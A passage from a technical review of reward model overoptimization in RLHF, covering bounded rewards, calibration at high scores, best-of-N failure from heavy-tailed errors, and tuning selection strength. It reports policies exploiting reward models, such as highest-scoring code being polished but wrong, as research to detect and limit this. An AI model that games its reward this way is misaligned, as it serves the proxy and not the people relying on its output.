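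The critic therefore probably explains much of the collapse in the main comparison, while the incentive explains a milder problem that remains when there is no critic. The log-sigmoid's poor final result fits this account, because the function flattens high scores as PAR does but leaves low ones unbounded, so the critic still has to predict very negative rewards. Standardization fits less well, because the policy still collapsed even though typical scores were a manageable size for the critic. Either occasional outliers were enough to destabilize the critic, or the incentive did more of the damage than the GRPO runs suggest.

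Switching from PPO to GRPO also doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. This division cancels linear transformations of the scores, and the runs with min-max rescaling and standardization did look like the run on the original scores. It also partly reverses squashing, for example in a group with centred scores of 3, 5, 7 and 9.

| Centred score | PAR reward | GRPO advantage, original scores | GRPO advantage, PAR |
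|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | −1.16 | −1.49 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.39 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.9999 | 1.16 | 0.60 |

PAR shrinks the range of rewards to 0.05, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales the advantages back up to their usual size. PAR's change to the relative spacing of the rewards remains, so the update no longer favours a score of 9 much over a score of 7. If PAR has a weaker effect under GRPO, the cause could partly be this rescaling and not only the missing critic. Training with RLOO, which has neither a critic nor the division, would separate the two causes better.

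The rescaling can itself cause harm. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generation, describes policies that exploited their reward models once the scores within each group became nearly equal, because GRPO turned tiny gaps into large advantages. Exploitation began earlier with the reward model whose scores varied less within groups. With that model, image quality began to collapse around step 160, with severe oversaturation, while the reward kept rising. The study compared only two reward models, so the difference in timing could have other causes.

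### One judge and one seed

Fu and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error bars for the policy runs. A single run shows that training on the original scores can fail completely, since noise could not plausibly turn a win rate of 70% into 0.1%, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how much the timing varies. That matters because they compare every policy at the end of one pass, when a run that would collapse shortly afterwards looks as good as one that never would.

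Smaller differences in win rate deserve less weight. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate is uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs. PAR's lead of 3.8 points over min-max rescaling is suggestive at best, and the ranking of the best checkpoints is close to arbitrary. The test set for monitoring training has only 256 prompts, which raises the uncertainty to about three points.

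DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of test responses in both orders, which reduces the effect of any preference for the response shown first. It may still share some of the reward model's biases, which would hide some exploitation. Fu and colleagues added a human check on 200 examples, which is enough to detect a badly mistaken judge but too few to settle differences of a few points.

### What bounding costs

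A ceiling compresses high scores whether they come from exploits or excellent answers. If the top response in the three-response example had a gold reward of 4, the sigmoid would have lowered the policy's gold reward from 1.44 to 1.36 at the same KL divergence. The loss is small there because the sigmoid also shifts probability to the second-best answer. It would be larger on tasks where the best responses are far better than good ones and the reward model correctly scores them higher.

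Bounding can also stall learning. Suppose half of a policy's responses to a prompt score 5 points above the reference and the other half score 6 points above it. The reward variance is 0.25 with the original scores but about 0.000004 with PAR. The policy then gets little training signal, as Fu and colleagues intend, whether or not the remaining differences are real. Unlike the log-sigmoid, the sigmoid also flattens differences between low scores, so PAR gives the policy almost nothing to learn from on a hard prompt where every response is far worse than the reference.

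Other terms also have less effect near the ceiling. Fu and colleagues' code subtracts 0.01 points for each token beyond 300 before it applies the transformation. For a response 9 points above the reference, 300 extra tokens lower the score by 3 points before the sigmoid but by only 0.002 after it. A developer who wants to discourage long answers at every level of quality would have to subtract the length penalty after the transformation.

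Raising the reference score as the policy improves would restore the signal among good responses, but it would also raise the level at which the reward flattens and eventually let the policy back into the region where the reward model fails. Clipping at one standard deviation above a running mean has this weakness, which may be why it failed in the comparison even though its output is bounded at every step. A fixed reference avoids the problem, but the developer has to decide in advance how much better than the starting policy a response can be before its score should no longer be trusted.

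## Calibration on average and among the highest-scoring responses

A developer who bounds a reward model's scores has to decide where they stop being trustworthy. Calibration on held-out pairs is an incomplete guide, because a reward model can be well calibrated on average and still be badly wrong about the highest-scoring responses. Calibration compares the model's implied probabilities with real preferences, averaged over every kind of pair in the test set, whereas an optimizer selects for the few responses that score highest.

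### Measuring and correcting calibration

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 1,000 held-out pairs and groups them by the probability the model assigns to the higher-scoring response. For simplicity, all the pairs in a group have the same score gap.

| Pairs | Implied probability | Share of pairs the favoured response won | Implied probability at T = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
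| 300 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The expected calibration error weights each group's error by the group's size, which gives 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.064.

A reward model can have low calibration error without being useful. One that gives every response the same score implies a probability of 0.5 for every pair, and it is perfectly calibrated if the test set lists the two responses in random order. Log loss, the ordinary training loss computed on held-out pairs, penalizes both uninformative and overconfident predictions. The model with identical scores has a log loss of 0.693. On the 200 most confident pairs in the table, the log loss is 0.640, and it would fall to 0.500 if the implied probability were the correct 0.80.

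Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with a single number. It divides every score gap by a temperature T, so the implied probability becomes σ(gap/T), and chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out pairs. At that value,

Σ gap · (σ(gap/T) − outcome) = 0,

where the sum runs over the pairs and the outcome is 1 if the favoured response won and 0 otherwise. For the pairs in the table, T is about 1.8, and the calibration error falls from 0.064 to 0.030. It doesn't reach zero because the three groups would need different temperatures, from 1.3 for the least confident to 2.1 for the most confident.

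Dividing all scores by the same temperature preserves every ranking, so best-of-N returns the same responses. In KL-penalized training, dividing the scores by 1.8 is equivalent to multiplying β by 1.8. The developer has halved the calibration error without making the reward model harder to exploit. Fitting a separate temperature for each type of task would change how strongly the penalty acts on different prompts, but not the order of responses to any one prompt.

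A temperature has more effect when a nonlinear function follows it. PAR, for example, uses a sigmoid of the centred score as the reward, so a temperature of 1.8 would lower the reward for a response 3 points above the reference from 0.95 to 0.84. The reward would also level off at a higher original score.

### When the policy moves away from the held-out pairs

A reward model's calibration error depends on which pairs of responses it is measured on. In the three-response example, the reward model scores a plain answer 0, a better answer 1 and an exploit 4, while their true quality is 0, 1 and −1. If true quality determines preferences through the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores imply exactly the right probability that the better answer is preferred to the plain one. But they imply a 0.98 probability that the exploit is preferred to the plain answer, when the correct probability is 0.27.

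The starting policy produces the exploit 1% of the time. On pairs sampled from this policy, the calibration error is only 0.014, and most developers would call the reward model well calibrated. The optimal policy at β = 1 produces the exploit 32% of the time, and the same reward model has a calibration error of 0.32 on pairs sampled from that policy.

Fitting a new temperature on the new pairs would not solve the problem. The reward model gives the exploit a higher score in pairs that the exploit usually loses, and no positive temperature changes which response scores higher. For these pairs, temperature scaling can at most push the implied probability towards 0.5.

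An early study of RLHF, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), found that Anthropic's reward models had good calibration on held-out pairs but problems at high scores. The study compared the gap between two responses' scores with how often people had preferred the higher-scoring response. Models trained only on helpfulness data were well calibrated, and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

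To test robustness, they split the comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then optimized a policy against one reward model and scored the policy's responses with the other. The two models' scores agreed at first, but as scores rose, the model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust. Both halves came from the same pool of annotators, so this test would miss any mistake that the two reward models shared.

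Fu and colleagues checked calibration more directly during their PPO experiments. They compared how often the policy's response beat the starting policy's, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, with the probability of winning implied by the reward model's scores. The two figures rose together until the implied probability reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.4. Above that, the implied probability predicted the win rate poorly. The methods that changed the reward model itself, such as an L2 penalty or averaging several models' weights, were less well calibrated overall than those that only transformed its scores.

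This check can't show whether high scores are unreliable in themselves. The policy's scores and its distance from the starting model rose together in training, so the reward model may have failed because the responses had become unfamiliar. The 0.8 limit also comes from one small reward model and one dataset, so a developer could not assume that it applies elsewhere.

Reward-model calibration is also separate from the accuracy of a language model's stated confidence in its answers, though the two can interact. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that the reward model ArmoRM scored the same good answer higher with high stated confidence than with low in 2,884 of 2,973 cases.

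### Best-of-N and the calibration curve

Best-of-N depends on how a response's rank relates to its true quality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes this relation with a calibration curve. Let u be the share of responses to the same prompt that score lower than a given response, and let Q(u) be the average gold reward of responses at u. A response at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of the others.

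All N samples fall below position u with probability u^N, so the position of the highest-scoring one has density N·u^(N−1). The average gold reward under best-of-N is therefore

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. As N grows, the density moves towards u = 1. With one sample, the top 1% of responses supplies the result 1% of the time. With 64 samples, it does so 47% of the time.

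Suppose Q(u) = 0.3 + 0.5u for the lowest-scoring 98% of responses, so quality rises with score, but the top 2% are exploits with a gold reward of 0.2.

| N | 1 | 6 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Gold reward if Q kept rising | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Gold reward peaks at N = 6, and by N = 64 best-of-N does much worse than picking a response at random. Only 4% of randomly chosen pairs include one of the exploits, so the defect would barely affect the score on a benchmark based on random pairs.

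An additional sample affects the result only if it outscores the best of the first N. The probability that it carries the winner past position u is u^N · (1 − u), which is largest at u = N/(N + 1). The gain from one more sample is the sum of the rises and falls in Q, weighted by these probabilities:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u).

If the calibration curve Q never falls, every term is positive or zero, so more samples never lower the gold reward V. Gui and colleagues prove a more general result, that the curve of V against N can have fewer turns than Q but never more. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V does the same or moves in only one direction, so a developer can safely stop at the first N where another sample doesn't raise V.

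If a reward model is miscalibrated only among its highest-scoring responses, the smaller that group is, the larger N must be for best-of-N results to reveal the problem. If two reward models have the same calibration curve except in the top 0.1% of responses, their best-of-10 results differ by at most 1% of the range of gold rewards. At N = 1,000, the difference can be 63% of the range. No test with a limited number of samples can therefore rule out a fall in gold reward at larger N.

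### Which errors make the curve turn down

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and the true quality has an upper limit. A very high score can come from high quality, a large error or both. How strongly it indicates high quality depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

In the following example, half of all responses are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0). The table shows the chance that a response with a given score is good.

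| Distribution of errors | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 for good responses and 2 for bad | 67% | 1.5% | Nearly 0% |

Each one-point increase in the size of a Gaussian error reduces its probability by a larger factor than the last. To score 20, a bad response needs an error of 20 while a good one needs only 19, and an error of 20 is hundreds of millions of times less likely than an error of 19. Best-of-N therefore keeps improving with more samples, but slowly, because the top score rises less and less. This agrees with the earlier point that independent normal noise can't by itself make gold reward fall.

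Under a Laplace distribution, an error becomes less likely by the same factor with each additional point. Above a certain score, higher scores give no more information about quality, and gold reward levels off.

Student's t distribution has heavy tails. An error of 20 is almost as likely as an error of 19, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and best-of-N eventually returns to the average quality of a random response. If some finite N does better than random, gold reward must therefore peak and then fall. For the half-good, half-bad example, Gui and colleagues calculate the best N as 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and between 22 and 24 with five. The peak comes at a smaller N with fewer degrees of freedom because the tails are heavier. Even if only a tiny share of the errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian, quality eventually returns to the average.

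Errors can also depend on response quality, in which case even Gaussian noise can be harmful. The highest scores come mostly from the type of response whose scores vary most. If the scores of bad responses vary most, best-of-N ends up selecting bad responses and does worse than random choice. Errors that depend on quality seem more realistic than independent errors for a reward model that scores ordinary answers consistently but strange ones erratically.

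### Tests on simulated and real responses

Gui and colleagues first simulated 162 combinations of error distribution, distribution of true quality and correlation between score and quality, with N up to 512. The main 54 combinations drew true quality uniformly from a fixed range. As N grew, gold reward clearly turned down in 24 of them, rose throughout in 20 and levelled off or gave no clear result in 10. It never clearly fell with Gaussian or Laplace errors, but it fell at every correlation tested with Student's t errors of six or fewer degrees of freedom.

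A stronger correlation between score and quality delayed the failure but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later drop from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale from about −1.7 to 1.7.

Another 12 simulations used Gaussian errors whose size depended on quality. When the worst responses had the largest errors, gold reward fell in four of six cases. In one of these four, gold reward peaked at N = 32 and had dropped 0.60 by N = 512, even though the scores ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

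#### Mathematics answers

In a test on real responses, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and four reward models each scored all of the answers. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, there was no statistically significant fall in correctness, either on these problems or on a set of easier, school-level ones.

One reward model, Tulu-3 8B, failed when it was given the answers without the questions. Correctness peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8 points). The calibration curve also reversed at the highest scores. The top 1% of answers by score were correct 5.4 points more often than the average answer when the questions were included, but 3.1 points less often when they were left out.

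The missing questions may not have caused this failure. When the researchers replaced each question with a placeholder, the fall was only 0.8 points and could have been chance. The answer-only version also presented each answer as if a user had written it, which is not how a reward model normally receives text. The experiment confirms that a fall in best-of-N comes with a turn in the calibration curve, but the researchers had to use an artificial input to produce this result.

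#### Failures in code generation

The broadest test used public data in which 13 reward models had scored responses to five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, Gui and colleagues calculated the tail excess, the correctness of the four highest-scoring responses minus that of all 32. The tail excess was negative in six combinations, all on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python programs.

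| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ordered correctly | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Loss by N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

For four of the six, any selection by score made the results worse. Only Eurus-7B had a statistically clear rise and fall. The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, more often contained a docstring describing the function, and more often came with explanatory prose, but they less often included examples or tests.

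The six reward models did poorly on average as well as among the highest-scoring responses, and none ordered more than 54% of the pairs correctly. Ordinary ranking accuracy therefore predicted where a lower N would help almost as well as tail excess did. The AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.983 for tail excess and 0.972 for ranking accuracy. This difference is well within the margin of error. Only nine of the 130 half-datasets tested were positive cases, meaning that a lower N would help.

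The spread of the top scores did much worse, at 0.355, when guessing would give 0.5. Finding out whether a reward model's highest-scoring responses are good requires labels for those responses, because the score distribution doesn't show it.

These tests also cover only small KL divergences, 2.5 nats when sampling 32 responses and 4.5 nats when sampling 256. Failures were rare within that range, but reinforcement learning often takes a policy further from its starting point.

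### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Heavy-tailed errors also defeat a KL penalty, as Kwa and colleagues proved. The reason is a comparison of costs and gains. Suppose a policy raises the probability of some output from p to a larger but still small value α. The KL divergence increases by about α · log(α/p). If the output scores t points above average, the expected score rises by about α · t. The cost per point gained is therefore roughly

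log(α/p) / t.

If high scores are exponentially rare, log(1/p) grows at least in proportion to t, so log(1/p) per point of score doesn't shrink to zero. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) per point shrinks towards zero as t rises. For example, when p is 1/t², log(1/p) is only 2 · log t, which grows more slowly than t.

Bounding the scores prevents this failure in KL-penalized training, but best-of-N would go on selecting the same responses.

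Light tails give more protection, but only under strict conditions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has no upper limit, and quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, gold reward rises without limit as β approaches zero. They also describe a case in which light-tailed errors depend on quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks responses from the noisy middle range, and quality stops improving. (The paper gives the limiting quality as 0, but the best responses in that range are the likeliest to reach a high score, so the limit is 1.)

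Most of their tests on two open reward models suggested light tails. The exception was an outlier in Starling-7B's scores on random token sequences, which could indicate a heavy tail. Starling-7B's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama 2 chat model looked roughly normal. The researchers regard those responses as the more relevant test because a policy starts from a language model, not from random text.

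Starling-7B is also the reward model that lost 16.5 points on Python programs in Gui and colleagues' tests. The simplest reading is that light tails don't prevent exploitation when a reward model systematically prefers polished mistakes, although the samples differ, so Starling-7B's scores may have heavier tails on code. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues suspect that gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the proxies' errors depended on quality, not because the errors had heavy tails.

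### Tuning the strength of selection

A developer who can label some responses can use the labels to decide how strongly to select. Gui and colleagues tested this on the public data, using half of the prompts to calculate tail excess and, where it was negative, to choose a lower N. They measured correctness on the other half. On the six failing combinations, limiting N raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points compared with best-of-32. Across all 65, the average gain was 0.9 points, since most of the reward models needed no limit.

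A softer rule did almost as well. It chose at random among all 32 responses, giving more weight to higher-ranked ones, and used the labelled half to set how steeply the weights rose with rank. It gained 9.2 points on the same six combinations and 0.7 points overall.

#### HedgeTune

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes HedgeTune, a general method of this kind. It requires proxy and gold scores for a set of responses, and the gold scores can come from a larger reward model or another trusted judge. HedgeTune replaces each proxy score with its position among the others, then searches for the selection strength at which a slight increase no longer raises the average gold reward.

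In soft best-of-N, sharper selection helps as long as u and gold reward have a positive covariance among the responses being selected, because the higher-scoring responses are then still better on average. The best setting is where this covariance reaches zero.

HedgeTune can also tune best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of samples to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. This variant comes very close to the optimal policy under a KL penalty. When the scores are evenly distributed, it needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence to reach the same average proxy reward. A developer could use best-of-Poisson to estimate how a given β would affect gold reward before training a policy, although real training may not reach the theoretical optimum.

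The paper tests HedgeTune in two settings. In the first, the researchers took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5%. From about N = 50 onward, soft best-of-N with a tuned setting achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-N. In the second, they trained 44-million-parameter proxies on a gold model's preferences and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. HedgeTune located the peak when gold reward rose and then fell, and it correctly returned a setting with no selection when the proxy was misleading from the start.

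The theorem behind the search is too strong. It states that gold reward has at most one peak or trough, whatever the true reward, but gold reward can have both. For example, suppose gold reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-N, average gold reward rises to 0.60 at N = 3, falls to 0.01 at N = 100 and is almost 1 at N = 100,000. Gui and colleagues' version of the theorem avoids the problem by counting the turns in the calibration curve. A developer can also plot the whole curve of gold reward against N instead of searching for a single peak.

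In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) use a simplified mathematical model to study how the best number of samples, N, and the best selection temperature depend on the quality of the reward. A linear regression model makes predictions, and a judge scores each one by its distance from the judge's own prediction, which may be wrong. More samples always reduce the error if the judge is nearly right, but if it is badly wrong, the error grows once N passes its best value. For a fixed N, there is also a best temperature, which is lower for better judges. They also observed a best N and a best temperature in tests with small language models on school mathematics.

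#### Temper and tilt

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend HedgeTune by fitting how far to trust the language model as well as the reward model. The chosen policy is proportional to

π₀(y)^a · exp(w · r(y)),

where a and w are weights fitted on labelled examples. With a = 1, this is the optimal policy under a KL penalty, and w equals 1/β. Values of a above 1 favour responses that the language model itself considers likely. The reward weight w can also be negative, which reverses the reward model's ranking.

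They tested this on multiple-choice science questions, using a vision-language model that answered 63.4% correctly by sampling and 66.1% by always giving its most likely answer. An artificial reward model favoured the right answer at a rate they set. They fitted the two weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. The fit relied almost entirely on the rewards when the reward model was accurate, and shifted weight to the language model as that accuracy fell.

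Below about 40% accuracy, roughly what guessing would achieve, the fitted reward weight w became negative. The reward model was then wrong often enough that a low score was evidence that an answer was good. If w can't be negative, as in HedgeTune, the best option is to ignore the rewards. However, a negative weight reverses the whole ranking, so it would not suit a reward model that is reliable for most responses and misleading only among the highest-scoring ones.

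In a second experiment on school mathematics, Wang and colleagues combined the likelihoods that four small language models gave to each answer, again fitting the weights on 200 examples. With answers from Gemma-3-1B, choosing the highest combined score gave an average accuracy of 62.8%, against 59.4% for the strongest best-of-N baseline and 43.7% for simple sampling. With answers from Phi-3.5, the strongest of the four models, the accuracies were 84.3%, 84.5% and 81.5% respectively, so the fitted weights did not improve on best-of-N.

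#### What tuning leaves in place

Tuning the strength of selection limits the damage from reward model errors among the highest-scoring responses, but doesn't correct those errors. In the example with 2% exploits, the best N gives a gold reward of 0.66. If the reward model ranked the exploits below all the other responses, the gold reward could reach almost 0.79 with enough samples.

The labels also apply only to the policy that produced the responses. On Python programs written by Llama 3, the four responses that Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13 points more often than average, and raising N to 32 lowered accuracy only 1.1 points from its peak. On programs written by Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were correct 12.7 points less often than average, and accuracy fell 17.8 points from its peak. A limit fitted on one model's programs would therefore be wrong for the other's. The same problem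 arises within a single reinforcement learning run because the policy keeps changing, so a developer would need to keep labeling new high-scoring responses.

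## Testing whether a change in training made a reward model harder to exploit

A developer might train two reward models on the same comparisons, one with the ordinary loss and one with label smoothing, and run PPO against each at the same β for the same number of steps. If the policy trained on the smoothed model ends with the higher gold reward, the smoothed model may be harder to exploit, or its narrower score gaps may only have kept the policy closer to its starting point.

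Training speed causes the same confusion when there is no penalty. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence without a penalty grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a policy that has made half as much progress has only about a quarter of the KL divergence. With a margin term, the policy moves further at the same β, which can look like faster learning early in a run and worse exploitation later.

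### A fair comparison

Five steps separate a real improvement from slower optimization:

1. Train reward models that differ only in the loss, with the same base model, pairs and number of passes, and with several random seeds for each loss.
2. Sample responses from the starting policy to a common set of prompts, and divide each model's scores by their average standard deviation within a prompt.
3. Optimize against every model at many strengths, by varying N for best-of-N or β for reinforcement learning.
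4. Plot gold reward against KL divergence, with a separate chart for each optimizer.
5. Compare the height of the peak and the KL divergence at which it occurs, and check whether the difference exceeds the variation between seeds.

If the two curves coincide, smoothing only slowed the policy down. If the smoothed model's curve peaks higher or later, the model is harder to exploit.

If the margin is based on ratings, the first step needs an extra control. The ratings add information about how strong each preference is, which the ordinary loss doesn't use, so an improvement could come from that information rather than from the wider gaps between scores. A constant margin, or ratings shuffled among the pairs, would widen the gaps without adding the information.

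The second step would be unnecessary in theory if the sweep over β were complete, because halving both the scores and β leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In practice a sweep covers only a few values of β, and giving the scores equal spread makes those values comparable across models. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale for a similar reason. Dividing all of a model's scores by one number preserves any uneven stretching of the gaps between them, which is part of what the test has to measure.

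The unmodified reward model also needs its own sweep of β, the KL penalty coefficient. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, PPO against a single reward model needed β = 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which reduced gold reward. When they used the lowest score from five reward models instead, β = 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of gold reward. The ensemble therefore seems to have done more than slow the policy's optimization, which a comparison at one value of β could not have shown.

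#### Cheaper sweeps

A developer can estimate a whole curve from one pool of responses. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses to each test prompt and scored them with both the proxy and the gold model. If the responses are sorted by proxy score, the one in position i from the bottom wins best-of-N in

C(i − 1, N − 1) of the C(8192, N) possible groups,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Weighting the gold rewards by these shares gives the expected result for every N at once. To approximate reinforcement learning, the researchers gave each response in the pool a weight proportional to exp(r/β), which yields the gold reward and KL divergence of the ideal policy without any training.

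Comparing many losses with this method takes little compute, but the comparison only covers policies near the starting policy. At N = 8,192, the result for each prompt depends on a single response. The reweighted policy's KL divergence cannot exceed log 8192, or about 9 nats, whereas PPO runs can pass 100 nats.

#### Noise in the peak

The highest point of a noisy curve tends to overstate the true peak. Choosing N or β on half of the prompts and measuring gold reward on the other half removes this bias.

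Variation between training runs is harder to deal with. If the standard deviation of the peak across seeds is 0.1, about six seeds per loss are usually enough to detect a difference of 0.2 between losses, but detecting a difference of 0.07 takes more than 30. Each seed should cover both stages, because two reward models trained on identical pairs can make different mistakes.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) set a good example in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They retrained the reward model over four rounds on responses from the latest policy, using eight seeds for nearly every setup. They then pooled the measurements from all seeds, grouped them by KL divergence and plotted the mean and standard deviation of gold reward in each group. The groups at high KL contain only the runs that moved furthest, which may not be typical, so a chart like this should also show how many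 runs are in each group.

Average rewards can also hide errors among the highest scores. Wolf and colleagues therefore standardized the proxy and gold rewards and compared their whole distributions. The mismatch grew again at high KL in every round, even as the gap between the average rewards narrowed.

### The shape of the curve

Formulas for the curve make two reward models easier to compare. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted

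best-of-N: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d).

The constant a mostly determines how fast gold reward rises at first, and b how fast overoptimization erodes the gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak.

| | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | (a / 2b)² | a² / 4b |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(2a/b − 2) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |

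On a reinforcement learning curve with a = 1 and b = 0.4, gold reward peaks at 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20. A run that reaches a KL of 100 ends with a gold reward of 0.79, while a run that has made half as much progress is at a KL of 25 and has a gold reward of 1.78. The second run looks more than twice as good, although both lie on the same curve. If a new loss really lowered b to 0.35, the peak would rise to 2.24 and move to a KL of 41.

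The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it on new data up to N = 60,000, where it still fitted well. For reinforcement learning, they could hold the coefficient *a* fixed across reward models of different sizes and let only *b* vary. Changes to the loss function may not follow that pattern, so a developer testing one should fit both coefficients.

Both formulas are empirical. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting policy. Both curves fall without limit as d grows, so neither can describe a gold reward that levels off.

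Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this at N = 1,000. Validation loss is therefore a useful baseline. A new training method that lowers both validation loss and exploitability may have made the reward model better overall without adding any special protection at high scores. The developer should fit a temperature to each model's scores before computing its ordinary loss, because otherwise the result depends partly on score scale.

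### The limit set by preference data

The height of the peak also depends on how much preference data the reward model has learned from. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit in a simplified model with a fixed stock of possible responses. The gold rewards of these responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

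σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The bound combines two limits. For the first, the researchers prove that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), which matches the square-root rise in gold reward at low KL.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average no more than 2pM of them suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response. The best of n normal draws lies at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean on average, which leads to the term with M. The researchers also construct a dataset that compares every pair among about √(2M) responses. When K and M are both large, it allows a gain within a factor of √2 of the bound. The achievable gain therefore scales as

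√(min(log M, K)).

For example, with p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 3.90σ. The two limits are equal at a KL divergence of 7.6 nats, and allowing more divergence than that does not increase the possible gain. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the 3.90σ limit by 4%, and using ten times as many raises it by 14%.

#### The fit to real reward models

To test the formula, the researchers trained Qwen3 proxies of three sizes on labels from their 70-billion-parameter gold model, a Nemotron reward model from Nvidia. The training data consisted of 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts that users had submitted to the LMArena chatbot arena. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached on 128 new prompts.

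For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-N, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √(log M) line explained 97–99% of the variation for all three proxies with noiseless labels, and 95–96% with random Bradley–Terry labels. Reweighting the pool gave almost the same results as best-of-N.

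The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. A linear function of log M explained 99.0% of the variation in the first case and fitted slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy with random labels. With noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. The researchers report no repeated training runs.

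Also, in the simplified model, a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. But the experiment tested the proxies on new responses to new prompts, so they had to generalize. The good fit therefore supports the formula more than the explanation behind it.

#### What a change of loss could still do

In the simplified model, the upper bound applies to any policy that learns from the comparisons, however the developer fits the reward model, so no margin term, smoothing or penalty can raise it. A better loss can only bring the peak closer to the bound. In the example, a loss that raised the peak by 14% would help as much as having ten times as much data and using it equally well. Real reward models also use knowledge from pretraining, and the loss may affect how well they use it, so the bound is less strict in practice. Aouad and colleagues trained every proxy with the ordinary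 pairwise loss, so their experiment doesn't show how much the loss matters.

The loss could have a larger effect beyond the peak. If each response's proxy score equals its expected gold reward given all the comparisons, then a policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward, however hard the developer optimizes. In this ideal case, gold reward levels off at the ceiling and never falls.

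Ordinary training doesn't produce the ideal score, because one lucky comparison can raise a response's score far above its expected gold reward. Iterative data smoothing moves the reward model closer to the ideal, but dividing every score by the same number doesn't, because it shrinks well-supported and accidental gaps by the same factor.

### Corrections that change the scale

The scale problem also arises when developers remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study corrections of the form

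corrected score = score − g · feature,

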